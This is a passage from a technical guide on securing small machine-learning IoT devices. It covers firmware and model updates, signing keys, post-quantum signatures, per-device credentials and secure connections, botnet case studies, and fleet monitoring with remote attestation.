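A new model can fail silently on old firmware. Suppose a doorbell's new model takes pixel values from −128 to 127, so the firmware has to subtract 128 from each camera value. A bright pixel of 200 should become 72. Older firmware that skips the subtraction passes on the byte unchanged, and as a signed value it is −56, a dark pixel. The model and firmware both have valid signatures and nothing crashes, but the doorbell may stop recognising people.

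The manifest can prevent this by listing the firmware versions that a model works with. Moran and colleagues' draft uses the term "component set" for parts that a device must update together. The device can write the new firmware and model to spare areas, check both, and then change a single record of which pair to start. A power cut then leaves the device with either the complete old pair or the complete new one.

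Rollback protection has to cover the model as well as the firmware. If only the firmware has a sequence number, an attacker can reinstall an older model that is known to be fooled by a particular sticker. Numbering the firmware and model separately closes this gap but allows many combinations. Four firmware versions and five models make 20 pairs, and few manufacturers will test them all. Manufacturers can keep testing manageable by releasing each firmware and model pair under a single number, together with its labels and alarm thresholds.

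The same problem occurs in chips with TrustZone-M, which usually hold one image for the Secure World and one for the Normal World. The problem is harder to solve in products with a second processor, such as a separate radio chip. Each processor installs its own image, and Moran calls replacing both images at once challenging.

### Finding room for the new version

According to Moran, a bootloader can recover from bad firmware only by starting another valid version already on the device or by obtaining a new one. This choice determines how much of the flash the product can use.

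Take a chip with 1 MB of flash, which is generous for this class of device. Somvanshi and colleagues write that flash is often below 1 MB and only rarely reaches 2 MB. A 64 KB bootloader leaves 960 KB, or two slots of 480 KB, and each slot has to hold the firmware and the model together. A product with 200 KB of firmware and a 400 KB model does not fit. Its developer can shrink the model to 280 KB, add a flash chip or choose another method:

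| Method | Room in 1 MB of flash | What the radio must carry | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, two slots | 480 KB for firmware and model | Everything | The old version starts |
| Full image, one slot and a recovery loader | 864 KB, if the loader takes 160 KB | Everything | The loader downloads again, and the product does nothing until it succeeds |
| Difference file | As in the layout it uses | Only the changes | As in the layout it uses |
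| Model only | Two slots of 280 KB for firmware, one of 400 KB for the model | The model | The firmware runs without a model |

Two slots are the safest choice when they fit, but most microcontrollers can't run the same image from both. They run code directly from flash, and the code works only at the address the manufacturer built it for. So either the bootloader swaps the two images after each update, or the manufacturer builds a version for each slot. A bootloader that swaps images must record its progress so that it can continue after a power cut. With two builds, the manifest lists both hashes and the device picks the build for its free slot.

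A recovery loader leaves more space for the product's software, but it must contain a radio driver and the code for checking signatures. These make it larger and more likely to have bugs, which the manufacturer may be unable to fix. This layout suits a pump sensor that can miss a day of readings better than it suits a heart monitor.

Difference files work best for small code fixes. The manufacturer has to prepare one for every version still in use, so a fleet with ten old versions needs ten files or a chain of them. If the installed version doesn't exactly match the one the file was made for, the device needs the full image.

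How much a difference file saves for a retrained model depends on how far the weights have moved. If no 8-bit weight changes by more than one step, each can go down, stay the same or go up, which takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to record. An update to 400,000 weights could then take about 80 KB instead of 400 KB. If the model is trained again from scratch, its weights have almost nothing in common with the old ones, so a difference file saves very little.

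Replacing only the model also avoids reinstalling code that works. The 400 KB area in the table has no spare copy, so the firmware needs a fallback if the new model fails, such as using only the motion sensor. RIOT-ML is an open-source toolkit for testing and updating models on boards that run RIOT, a small operating system. Huckelberry and colleagues say it has some security controls but warn that it may give attackers more code to target. This is plausible because an update system adds network code and a manifest reader to the device.

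The survey gives malicious model updates a CVSS score of 7.5, or "high", one of the two highest scores it assigns. Somvanshi and colleagues also name the security of over-the-air updates as a gap in TinyML research. Measuring memory use and speed alone would not show whether an update system is safe to use on thousands of devices. A useful evaluation of RIOT-ML or any similar system would also cut the power at random moments, drop packets, offer old models, and count the boards that do not recover.

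Updates can also leak the model. RFC 9019 requires updates to be signed but makes encryption optional. That is reasonable for ordinary firmware, but anyone who records an unencrypted model as it is sent gets the weights without opening a device. A manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret has to encrypt the update as well as the device's flash memory.

### Sending 500 KB by radio

A long-range radio shows how slow an update can be. Assume an image of 500,000 bytes, no packet overhead, a receiver that uses 30 mW, and a rule that a transmitter may be active only 1% of the time. With *S* bytes, a rate of *R* bits per second, a permitted share *d* and a receiving power *P*,

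airtime = 8*S*/*R*, total time = airtime/*d*, and energy = *P* × airtime.

The two rates below are the fastest and slowest that LoRaWAN, a common long-range system, offers on an ordinary 125 kHz channel in Europe:

| | 5.47 kbit/s | 250 bit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Airtime | 12 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Total time at 1% | 20 hours | 18.5 days |
| Energy for reception | 22 J | 480 J |
| Share of a 0.65 watt-hour coin cell | 0.9% | 21% |

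At the fast rate, the update uses very little of the battery's energy but takes 20 hours, so time is the tighter limit as long as the device can sleep between packets. If it left its receiver on throughout, it would use about 2,200 J, nearly all the energy in the coin cell. For the device to sleep between packets, the gateway has to announce when it will send, and the device needs a clock accurate enough to wake it at the right moment.

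Transmission rules differ between regions and sometimes between neighbouring frequencies. Parts of the European 868 MHz band allow a device to transmit 10% of the time, which would shorten the 18.5-day transfer to less than two days. The United States limits the length of each transmission on the comparable band, which can rule out the slowest settings. A designer should look up the limits for every country of sale before choosing an update method.

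The limit applies to the gateway's transmitter, so sending the image to 1,000 devices one at a time, at 20 hours each, would take more than two years. A broadcast reaches all of them in 20 hours, but it cannot rely on a secure connection to each device, so all the protection has to be in the manifest and the image. Devices of other types may also receive the broadcast, and the class identifier keeps them from installing the image.

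Lost packets complicate broadcasting. At the slow rate, a packet carries about 50 bytes of data, so the image needs 10,000 packets. A device that misses 1% of them lacks about 100. With 1,000 devices, at least one device will lack almost any given packet, so resending all the missing ones would mean sending almost the whole image again. Instead, the gateway can send a few hundred extra packets, each calculated from many of the original ones, and each device can use them to reconstruct whatever it missed.

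Shrinking the file helps more than any change to the radio settings. A 25 KB difference file needs 37 seconds of airtime at the fast rate, which the 1% limit spreads over about an hour. At the slow rate, it cuts the wait for an urgent fix from 18.5 days to 22 hours.

### Old components in new products

A manufacturer can send an update only after it knows one is needed, and many manufacturers do not know what their firmware contains. *A 20-Year-Old IoT Vulnerability Is Still Shipping in a 2026 Home Camera* (Pesce, July 2026) describes a cheap indoor camera from Wansview that contained a small web server with a flaw disclosed in 2002. Anyone on the same network could use a single request to read any file on the camera, including passwords and a token for the manufacturer's cloud service.

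Pesce works for Finite State, which sells tools for finding such components, but the facts support the recommendation to keep an inventory. The flaw had a public catalogue number and a public exploit, so one search for the server's name and version would have found it. AjCloud, a platform maker whose products other brands relabel, supplied the camera's software, and no company in that supply chain had run the search.

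Wansview removed the web server and sent the fix automatically to every online camera. Removing the server was better than patching it, because the server only delivered saved video images, which Wansview could provide another way. VulnCheck's *AJCloud AJY IPC Firmware Path Traversal via jdbhttpd* lists the flaw under AjCloud's firmware instead of Wansview's name and gives the same fixed version. It is unclear whether other brands have passed that version on to their customers, as SC Media's *Two-decade-old vulnerability found in Wansview security camera* (2026) notes.

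Microcontrollers inherit old code in the same way. FatFs is a free library that lets small devices read memory cards and USB sticks, and Espressif and STMicroelectronics both include it in their development kits. *Six FatFs bugs, one very large blast radius* (2026), from the security company runZero, describes flaws that a manual audit missed in 2017 and that an AI coding assistant made easy to find nine years later. runZero first published seven flaws, but one was a mistake, and NVD's *CVE 2026 6685* records its withdrawal.

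Two of the remaining six flaws affect some update procedures. One lets an attacker put a false file size on a card. If the device trusts that size when it reads the file into memory, the attacker may be able to run code. The other can crash a device while it is writing, which may leave it unusable if this happens during an update. Signing the firmware does not help if the update is on a card, because the device has to read the card's file system before it can find the manifest and check the signature.

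runZero's *FatFS long filename overflow in downstream callers* (2026) gives the dates. The company found the first flaws on 17 March and wrote to the maintainer on 20 April. Japan's coordination centre for security flaws then tried three times in Japanese, and neither got an answer. A large company that uses the library replied but did not want the full details. Publication followed on 1 July.

Security Affairs' *Seven Bugs in FatFs Put IoT and Embedded Devices at Risk* reports that a single developer maintains FatFs, and that only one of the flaws had a fix in the library itself. Even that fix reaches a product only if the manufacturer updates its copy of FatFs. Many manufacturers have modified their copies, so they cannot simply replace a file. One flaw is mostly in the code around the library. That code may reserve too little memory for long file names, and each manufacturer has to find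 the problem separately.

Reliable figures on how long small devices stay unpatched are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from larger equipment. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026) summarises a count of 373 security advisories for network equipment over five weeks. Of the 38 that fixed flaws attackers were already exploiting, 33 concerned third-party components. In each of those 33 cases, customers had to wait for the component's fix and then for the equipment maker to rebuild its firmware.

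In October 2026, attackers switched off the cooling in hundreds of French supermarkets, and some units reportedly reached 50°C. According to *The Pain in the Cold Chain* (Logan, 2026), the manufacturer, Danfoss, had published fixes, but they reportedly had not reached the older controllers under attack. Logan, who works for Finite State, gave AI agents a vulnerable version of the firmware without telling them what to look for, and they found two of its three known flaws within hours.

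Logan estimates that getting a fix onto installed devices takes months but offers no measurement, and cases that made the news cannot show the usual delay. Manufacturers could easily publish better numbers, because their servers record when each release came out and when each device first reported running it. A buyer would learn more from the share of devices still on the old version after 30, 90 and 365 days than from a promise of regular updates.

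### Theft of the signing key

Anyone who can sign updates can run code on the whole fleet without physical access to a device. A manufacturer can keep its private key in a tamper-resistant module that never releases it, but Moran and colleagues point out that this is not enough. An attacker who takes over the server connected to the module can have it sign anything. Malware on a developer's computer can also insert code before the update is signed, so the altered update will carry a valid signature.

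Keeping the signing computer off the internet helps, as does building each release on two separate machines. If the two images are identical, an attacker would have had to infect both machines to alter the build. Someone should compare the images' hashes on a third computer before signing. For important installations, the device can require signatures from both the manufacturer and the operator, so that one stolen key is not enough to approve an update.

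The manufacturer also has to plan for the theft of its release key. RFC 9124 allows a chain of keys, in which the device permanently trusts a root key that stays offline. The root key signs a statement that names the current release key. If someone steals the release key, the manufacturer signs a new statement naming a replacement, and each device switches when it receives that statement. Devices that are asleep or out of range keep trusting the stolen key until the new statement reaches them.

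Losing the root key is much worse. If the chip's fuses hold the hash of only one key, the manufacturer has no other key to switch to. Many chips have room for several hashes, so the manufacturer can guard against this at almost no cost by storing spare ones in the factory, provided it keeps the matching private keys in different places.

### Signatures for devices with long lives

A large quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key in the signature schemes that most devices use today. In 2021, Moran gave 2030 as a worst-case estimate for when this might be possible. A sensor installed in 2026 may still be in service in 2036 with the same boot ROM. RFC 9019 therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures, such as hash-based ones, for start-up code in ROM.

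A hash-based signature needs no mathematics beyond the hash function. In LMS, a standard hash-based scheme, the signer starts with secret random numbers and hashes each one 255 times. The final values together determine the public key. To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals the number obtained after 100 hashes. The device hashes it another 155 times to get the final value, and checks the final values against the public key. An attacker could hash a revealed number further to sign a higher byte value, but can't reverse the hash to sign a lower one. To prevent the first kind of forgery, the signer also signs a checksum that falls when any byte of the message is raised, so the attacker would have to reverse a hash to sign the new checksum.

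The firmware's hash has 32 bytes and the checksum two, so a signature contains 34 numbers of 32 bytes, or 1,088 bytes. Each set of chains can safely sign only once. The signer therefore prepares 1,024 sets and combines them in a tree, and 10 further hashes show that a set belongs to it. With those 320 bytes and 44 bytes of other data, the signature has 1,452 bytes. The times below are estimates for a 120 MHz microcontroller. For the hash-based schemes, they assume 3,000 processor cycles per hash:

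| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve (not quantum-resistant) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | About 10 to 150 ms, depending on the code |
| LMS, chains of 255 hashes | 1,452 bytes | 56 bytes | 110 ms |
| LMS, chains of 15 hashes | 2,508 bytes | 56 bytes | 13 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | About 13 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 50 ms |

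None of these overheads is a serious obstacle. At 250 bits per second, the shorter LMS signature adds 44 seconds of airtime to an update that already takes 4.4 hours, and even the longest signature in the table adds only about four minutes. The time taken to check a signature hardly matters for an update, but it may matter for a sensor that checks one whenever it wakes.

The main danger of LMS is that the manufacturer's signing system might use the same set of chains for two different images, which may let an attacker combine the signatures and forge a third. Reuse can happen when somebody restores the system from a backup that contains an old count. The limit of 1,024 signatures is not a problem, since they would last a century at ten releases a year. SLH-DSA doesn't need a count, so a manufacturer that doubts its record-keeping may prefer it despite the larger signature.

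Many chips have boot ROMs that can check only older types of signature, which a quantum computer could forge. The bootloader on these chips can still require a hash-based signature for every update. An attacker who forged a bootloader would then need another way to write it to flash, such as physical access. Encrypted models need attention sooner, because if an update's decryption key is encrypted with an older public-key method, someone can record the update now and decrypt the model once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

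### When to leave a device alone

Sometimes an update does more harm than the flaw it fixes. At the slow radio rate, each full image uses a fifth of a coin cell's charge, so five updates would empty the battery. An update can also remove a function that people rely on. Moran and colleagues describe an operator who uses a feature in a safety system without the manufacturer's knowledge, so an update that drops the feature makes the system unsafe. This risk justifies testing an update first and letting the operator approve it, but it seldom justifies refusing the update permanently.

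The risk of breaking devices is usually a weak reason not to update them. If one update in 1,000 fails beyond recovery and a technician's visit costs $150, updating 10,000 devices leads to $1,500 in visits. A flaw that exposes the whole fleet would cost far more. The risk is a stronger reason when a device is inside a patient or at the bottom of the sea, where a failure could be more harmful or harder to repair.

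Leaving a device without updates is defensible if an attacker cannot reach the flaw, or if exploiting it gives them only one cheap device. A vibration sensor that only transmits, has a closed debug port and shares no keys with other sensors may meet both conditions. A bug in its command parser does not matter because the sensor never receives commands, but the same bug would matter a great deal in a doorbell that does. Flock's decision to keep an old Android version on its oldest cameras is harder to defend, because those cameras are online and thieves can reach them.

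When a full update cannot be delivered, the device must be protected in another way. France's cybersecurity agency reportedly told operators to disconnect the vulnerable refrigeration controllers from the internet, which stops remote attackers but also prevents staff from checking the temperature from home. Pesce recommends putting such devices on their own part of the network and blocking incoming connections. On a microcontroller, the manufacturer may be able to switch off the vulnerable function with a short signed configuration change, which needs a few hundred bytes instead of 500 KB.

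The owner should also record which flaw remains, why an attacker cannot use it, and when the device will be replaced. That reasoning can suddenly become wrong, for example when somebody connects the sensor to a new gateway that accepts commands from the internet. The owner should also budget for the replacement, because a device that nobody can update will eventually have a flaw that isolation does not protect against.

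## Giving each device its own credentials and a secure connection

A device that fetches an update or sends an alert has to prove its identity to the server and check the server's identity in return. It does this with credentials such as passwords and keys. If many devices share a credential, or one account can open them all, an attacker needs to steal only one secret to reach the whole fleet. The API key shared by the apps on Flock's cameras may be such a secret.

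### One account for 150,000 cameras

The breach at Verkada in March 2021 is unusually well documented because the US government sued the company after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that an intruder took over a support account with "Super Admin" rights, which Verkada's staff could use to look through customers' cameras when customers needed help. The account gave the intruder access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals. Verkada did not notice the breach until a news organisation that had heard from the intruder asked for comment.

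Verkada's *Summary* gives much smaller numbers, with 97 customers affected and at most 4,530 cameras accessed through the support website, about 3% of those within reach. The attackers also sent simple commands to 25 cameras. The figures are compatible because the larger one covers the cameras the attackers could have opened, while the smaller one covers those they opened in a few hours. A designer should plan for the larger one. The complaint also alleges that the attackers took password hashes, but Verkada found no evidence that they did.

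The complaint lists weak passwords among Verkada's failings, but they only partly explain the breach. According to Verkada, the attackers found administrator credentials on a misconfigured support server that was open to the internet. Verkada had encrypted the password for its support scripts, but the server could have it decrypted, so the attackers could too. A longer password would not have helped, but an account that could open only one customer's cameras at a time, with that customer's permission, would have limited the damage.

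Verkada settled the case. The FTC says the $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails, not for the breach. The proposed order also required a security programme with outside audits.

### Cameras, routers and TV boxes under remote control

Attackers who take over many devices often combine them into a botnet, a group of machines that they control remotely. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. Some of the botnets' attacks flooded targets with about 30 terabits of data per second, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

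One of the four, Kimwolf, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and at least 67% of them were running an Android debugging service that required no password. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a researcher who bought several of the affected TV box models found the service running on virtually all of them.

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but many of these boxes also contained software that rents out the owner's internet connection. A flaw in the rental services let attackers reach other devices on the same home network. Many of the services have since fixed the flaw, and the Kimwolf botnet has split into smaller ones.

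A device can also arrive already compromised. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced the end of a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, had built in the backdoor deliberately and sold access to criminals. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that the boxes had passed Google's security tests because they loaded the malware just after their first start. Investigators found the same malware in telehealth devices. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), an earlier botnet, BADBOX 2.0, also infected devices just after their first start, as well as through pre-installed malware and unofficial app stores.

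Attackers also still succeed by guessing passwords. *Operation CameraSwarm*, research by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign that compromised more than 14,530 Dahua cameras in 35 days. The campaign's password-guessing tool alone reached 12,324 addresses. On 1,923 cameras, the attackers added their own account, which survives a change of the owner's password and usually a factory reset. They reached another 283 cameras through Dahua's cloud by serial number, mostly without credentials.

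Unique passwords would not stop all of this. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) reports on a study that identified known flaws with available patches as by far the biggest risk to connected devices. According to *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026), the two types are routers and cameras, and attackers still try a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment. These machines mostly run Linux or Android. A microcontroller rarely has a command line or room for such malware, but all units of a model can still share the same key.

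### From the factory to the scrapheap

Enrolment gives each device its own identity and connects that identity to an owner. For the doorbell, it could work like this:

1. In the factory, the doorbell receives a private key and a certificate, a signed statement that links the matching public key to the doorbell's serial number.
2. At the first connection, the server sends a random number and the doorbell signs it. The server checks the signature and the certificate. A recording of an earlier connection is useless to an impostor because the number is new each time.
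3. The buyer claims the doorbell, for example by scanning a code from inside the box. The server then issues a second certificate for everyday use, valid for perhaps a year.
4. Before that certificate expires, the doorbell makes a new key and requests a new certificate.
5. When the owner sells the doorbell, the server ends the owner's access, and the doorbell erases its everyday key, its clips and the Wi-Fi password. It keeps the factory identity for the next owner.
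6. At the end of its life, the doorbell erases all its keys and the server permanently refuses its certificates.

A serial number must never be enough to claim or open a device, because serial numbers are often printed on the case or easy to guess. The transfer in step 5 is the hardest to design. If pressing a reset button is enough to claim a doorbell, a thief can register it as their own. If the previous owner has to release it first, an honest buyer may be left with an unusable doorbell. For an expensive device, a reasonable compromise is to require the release but let support staff override it if the buyer shows proof of purchase.

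Renewal fails most often for devices that have been offline. After two years in a warehouse, a sensor's everyday certificate will have expired, so the server should let the sensor enrol again with its factory certificate. The sensor must also verify the server's certificate, and it needs a reliable clock to check that certificate's expiry date and any expiry date on an update manifest.

Some developers switch off this check during testing and forget to switch it back on. The connection is still encrypted, but the device may be connected to an impostor who reads everything and passes it on. Huckelberry and colleagues give this man-in-the-middle attack a CVSS score of 7.5 and plain eavesdropping 6.5, both higher than any of the hardware attacks they rate.

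### Who makes the key

| | The factory injects the key | The device generates the key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the private key | Anyone who controls the factory's computer | Only the chip, if its firmware is honest |
| What a dishonest factory can do | Keep copies and impersonate any device later | Install firmware that leaks the key or makes a predictable one |
| Most likely accident | Somebody leaks or loses the file of keys | The chip has too little randomness at its first start |

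Generating keys on the device is usually better, because a dishonest factory would have to tamper with the firmware to steal them, and that leaves evidence, while copying a file of keys does not. The manufacturer can make tampering harder by having the chip accept only firmware that the manufacturer signed outside the factory. With either method, the factory can build extra units and sell them itself. To prevent those units from enrolling, the manufacturer can issue certificates from its own server and stop at the number of devices it ordered.

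A chip's source of randomness needs testing before production starts. If the chip's key depends on only 32 truly random bits, only about 4.3 billion keys are possible. In a batch of 100,000 devices, there is a 69% chance that at least two share a key. An attacker who can generate 50,000 keys per second could list them all in a day and then look up the private key of every device. The server should reject any public key it has already received, which catches duplicates but not predictable keys.

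Neither method protects customers from a manufacturer like Videostrong, which controls the firmware, the keys and the server.

Very small devices can use symmetric keys instead of certificates. The manufacturer keeps a master key on its server and calculates each device's key as

*K* = HMAC(master key, serial number),

where HMAC is a hash that needs a secret key. Opening one device reveals only that device's *K*. But a thief who copies the master key from the server can calculate all the others, so the manufacturer has to guard it as closely as a signing key.

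### Whether a microcontroller can run TLS

Huckelberry and colleagues write that TLS "cannot be implemented on these constrained devices". TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides check each other's certificates and agree on a temporary key for fast symmetric encryption. DTLS does the same for packets that may arrive out of order or not at all, which suits sensors that sleep between messages.

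Memory is the most obvious obstacle. TLS lets either side send blocks of up to 16 KB, so a simple program reserves 32 KB, one block for each direction. If the server agrees to blocks of 2 KB, 4 KB is enough. Assuming another 10 KB for certificates and calculations, TLS would take up these shares of a chip's working memory:

| Working memory | With 16 KB blocks | With 2 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 KB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
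| 32 KB | Does not fit | 44% |
| 64 KB | 66% | 22% |
| 340 KB | 12% | 4% |
| 1 MB | 4% | 1% |

These estimates are in line with the figures for wolfSSL, a TLS library for small devices. Its developers advertise 1 to 36 KB of working memory and 20 to 100 KB of program code. The survey's claim therefore holds for chips with about 10 KB of working memory, but not for the three boards in its own table. On chips with 32 to 64 KB, TLS and the model compete for working memory. A developer can reduce this competition by connecting only after an inference has finished, when the memory for intermediate results is free.

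The time and energy needed for a handshake are seldom prohibitive either. When both sides have certificates, the device performs about five public-key operations. Signing a proof took 230 ms on Kiri and colleagues' board. If every operation takes that long, the handshake needs about 1.2 seconds of computing and, at 30 mW, 35 millijoules. One handshake an hour would then use 13% of a 0.65 watt-hour coin cell in a year. Well-optimised code can be more than ten times as fast. The device can also keep a secret from the previous session to skip most of these operations in the next handshake.

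A slow radio can justify avoiding TLS. A handshake with ordinary certificates can take 2,500 bytes, which is 80 seconds of airtime at 250 bits per second. If the device and the gateway each send half and may transmit only 1% of the time, the handshake takes more than an hour. A Wi-Fi doorbell sends the same bytes in a fraction of a second, so there is no good reason to leave TLS out of it.

### Shorter messages and a lighter cipher

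For slow radios, the IETF has standardised two smaller protocols. EDHOC replaces the handshake, and OSCORE protects the messages that follow. In its most compact form, EDHOC needs three messages of 37, 45 and 19 bytes, 101 in total. Each fits into a single packet even at LoRaWAN's slowest rate. Under the same 1% limit, the exchange takes about three minutes.

Part of this saving comes from leaving out the certificates, which is possible because the two sides already hold each other's public keys and refer to them by a short number. A DTLS handshake that does the same shrinks to several hundred bytes. EDHOC's small size also depends on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM-768, a common quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a key, adds 2,272 bytes, more than 22 times the size of the whole EDHOC exchange.

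OSCORE's advantage over DTLS is that a gateway can pass on or store a message without being able to read it. With DTLS, a gateway that translates between two networks usually decrypts each message and encrypts it again, so someone who takes over the gateway can read those messages. OSCORE adds roughly a dozen bytes to each message, about as much as DTLS 1.3, the current version.

OSCORE numbers its messages, and the device must never use a number twice with the same key, or an eavesdropper may be able to work out parts of both messages. A sensor that loses its count whenever the battery is changed would reuse numbers. Writing the count to flash after every message would wear the flash out, so the sensor can instead save it after every 100 messages and skip ahead by 100 after a restart. Flash that survives 10,000 writes would then last for a million messages.

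Ascon is a family of encryption and hash functions that NIST standardised for constrained devices in August 2025. Its functions all repeat one simple operation on 40 bytes of memory. On a 32-bit Arm chip, optimised Ascon software needs roughly 60 processor cycles per byte for a short message. AES in its common CCM mode takes about 200 in software that resists timing attacks. For a 100-byte message on a 120 MHz chip drawing 30 mW, the comparison looks roughly like this:

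| | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting with Ascon | 0.05 ms | 0.0015 mJ |
| Encrypting with AES-CCM in software | 0.17 ms | 0.005 mJ |
| Sending at 5.47 kbit/s with 100 mW | 146 ms | 15 mJ |

In software, Ascon uses less than a third of the energy that AES does, but the saving is only about one four-thousandth of the energy the radio needs to send the message. Many microcontrollers also have an AES circuit that is faster than either algorithm in software. For most TinyML products, switching to Ascon is not worth losing compatibility with existing servers. It makes more sense on a chip without an AES circuit, or where an attacker can measure the chip's power use, because masking adds less overhead to Ascon than to AES.

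### What an eavesdropper still learns

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its timing or length. If a doorbell transmits only when it detects a person, someone with a cheap receiver can learn when the residents leave and return. If it instead sends either "person" or "no person" as text, the encrypted messages differ in length by three bytes, which reveals the model's answer.

Making all messages the same length adds little overhead. To hide their timing, the device must transmit on a fixed schedule, even when it has nothing to report. With the radio in the table, one 50-byte message every ten minutes uses about 1 joule a day, so a coin cell would last around six years if it powered nothing else. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for a pump sensor, although few people would want to spy on one. A doorbell has to report immediately, so its maker may have to accept that an observer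 can tell when it rings. A heartbeat wristband could send routine reports on a schedule and send unscheduled messages only in emergencies.

### Limiting what a captured device can do

Even with its own key, a stolen doorbell can log in until somebody cancels its credentials, and the damage it can do before then depends on its permissions. The server should let it upload its own clips and fetch its own settings and updates, and refuse everything else, including requests that name another doorbell's serial number. The server must take the device's identity from the certificate, not from the device's message. Oesch and colleagues note that even giving every device a different model does not help if the devices share credentials.

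Sen and Dasgupta suggest light protection on sensors and heavier safeguards on a more capable gateway. A gateway can block unexpected connections for a hundred sensors, but it should not hold a key that lets it impersonate them all.

Network separation limits what an attacker who gets past these checks can reach. The owner puts the devices on their own part of the network, where they can connect to the manufacturer's server but not to laptops or each other. Blocking connections from the internet is not enough, because Kimwolf spread between devices behind the same router. Offices have the problem too. The security firm Infoblox found that nearly 25% of its customers had looked up an internet address linked to Kimwolf since October 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A lookup does not prove an infection, but it suggests that many networks contain a device that should not be there.

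A Wi-Fi doorbell usually stores the password of the home network. Anyone who unscrews it and reads its flash memory may be able to join that network from the street, even if the manufacturer has secured its server. Putting the doorbell on a guest network with its own password prevents this at no cost, provided the router isolates the guest network from the main one.

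## Watching a large fleet and recovering compromised devices

Separate credentials and networks limit what a compromised device can reach, but somebody still has to notice the device and repair it. Companies do this for laptops with five standard controls, and each rests on an assumption that is often false for a small sensor:

| Control | What it assumes | Why it fails on small or rarely connected devices |
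|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Devices answer when an administrator searches the network | They are asleep or hidden behind a gateway |
| Endpoint software | There is an operating system and room for a monitoring program | A microcontroller often has neither |
| Vulnerability scans | Devices reply to probes with the names and versions of their software | They reply with too little or not at all, and some crash |
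| Central logs | The connection is permanent and sending data costs almost nothing | The radio is slow and drains the battery |
| Incident response | Staff can log in, copy the disk and reinstall | There is no login, and the device may be on a pole |

### Replacing the usual controls

An operator can build the inventory from records instead of searching for devices. The factory records each serial number, enrolment adds the owner, and every connection adds a date and a software version. Oesch and colleagues also recommend keeping an approved list for each device, covering its model, preprocessing code, inference runtime, accelerator settings and permitted versions. Each product needs its own limit on how long it can go without reporting. A doorbell that has been silent for an hour may need attention, while a sensor that reports once a day is overdue only after a day or two.

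The same records can replace most vulnerability scans. The manufacturer lists the components in each firmware version and compares the list with new advisories. If 100,000 devices run 12 versions, 12 comparisons cover all of them, including those that are asleep.

Sen and Dasgupta say that unreliable connections reduce central logging. Energy limits it too. A sensor that sent a 200-byte log entry every minute would send 288 KB a day. At 5.47 kbit/s with a 100 mW radio, that would take 42 joules a day and empty a 0.65 watt-hour coin cell in eight weeks. A 20-byte daily summary takes about 3 millijoules to send. It can hold counts of restarts, refused updates, failed signature checks, inferences and each kind of answer the model gave. The device can keep the details of recent events in a few kilobytes of flash and send them on request.

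Malware that controls the firmware can falsify these counts, but it cannot change summaries the server already holds or the gateway's record of which addresses the device contacted. The gateway's record is therefore better evidence when it disagrees with the device's counts.

Many embedded processors contain event counters, which can serve as a light substitute for endpoint software. *Software Unclonable Functions for IoT Devices Identification and Security* (2025) describes ConFirm, which counts events such as branches and memory operations while the firmware runs and compares the totals with those from clean runs. A later version learns the normal pattern from clean runs alone, so the device stores far fewer reference values. This method may catch added code, but it would probably miss a swapped model, because most microcontrollers run the same instructions whatever the weights are, so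 the counts would hardly change.

Incident response needs the most preparation, because each device must ship with firmware that contains the means to isolate and repair it.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed report by which a device shows a remote party what software it holds. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, set out the IETF's common vocabulary for it. The device is the attester, the server that judges its report is the verifier, and whoever acts on the judgment is the relying party. One server can play both of the last two roles. For a doorbell, the exchange could go like this:

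1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. A protected part of the doorbell, such as code in TrustZone-M's Secure World, hashes the firmware, the model and the settings. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The protected part signs the hashes together with the challenge, using a key that other software cannot reach. The signed message is the evidence.
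4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hashes with the manufacturer's approved values.
5. The verifier passes its result to the relying party, which might release the key that decrypts the model.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying evidence recorded before the compromise. The division of labour in step 2 matters just as much, because if the ordinary firmware measured itself, an altered version could report the approved hash. In a device with several start-up stages, each stage therefore measures the next, and no stage can be allowed to change the record of its own measurement.

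Hashing and signing take little energy. Hashing 600 KB at 30 processor cycles per byte takes 0.15 seconds at 120 MHz, and signing took 230 ms on Kiri and colleagues' board. At 30 mW, the two steps use 11 millijoules. Sending 200 bytes of evidence adds 29 millijoules at the fast radio rate, or 640 millijoules at 250 bits per second. Over a year, one report a day would use less than 1% of a coin cell's energy at the fast rate and about 10% at the slow one.

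Challenges put a heavier load on the gateway. At the slow rate and with a 1% transmission limit, the gateway needs about 14 hours to send a separate 16-byte challenge to each of 1,000 sensors. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a server regularly broadcasts one value that all devices include in their evidence. One broadcast then replaces the separate challenges, but the evidence may be as old as the interval between broadcasts. The verifier can also give a device a signed result to show to several servers until the result expires, so the device doesn't have to repeat the work for each server.

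### What attestation leaves out

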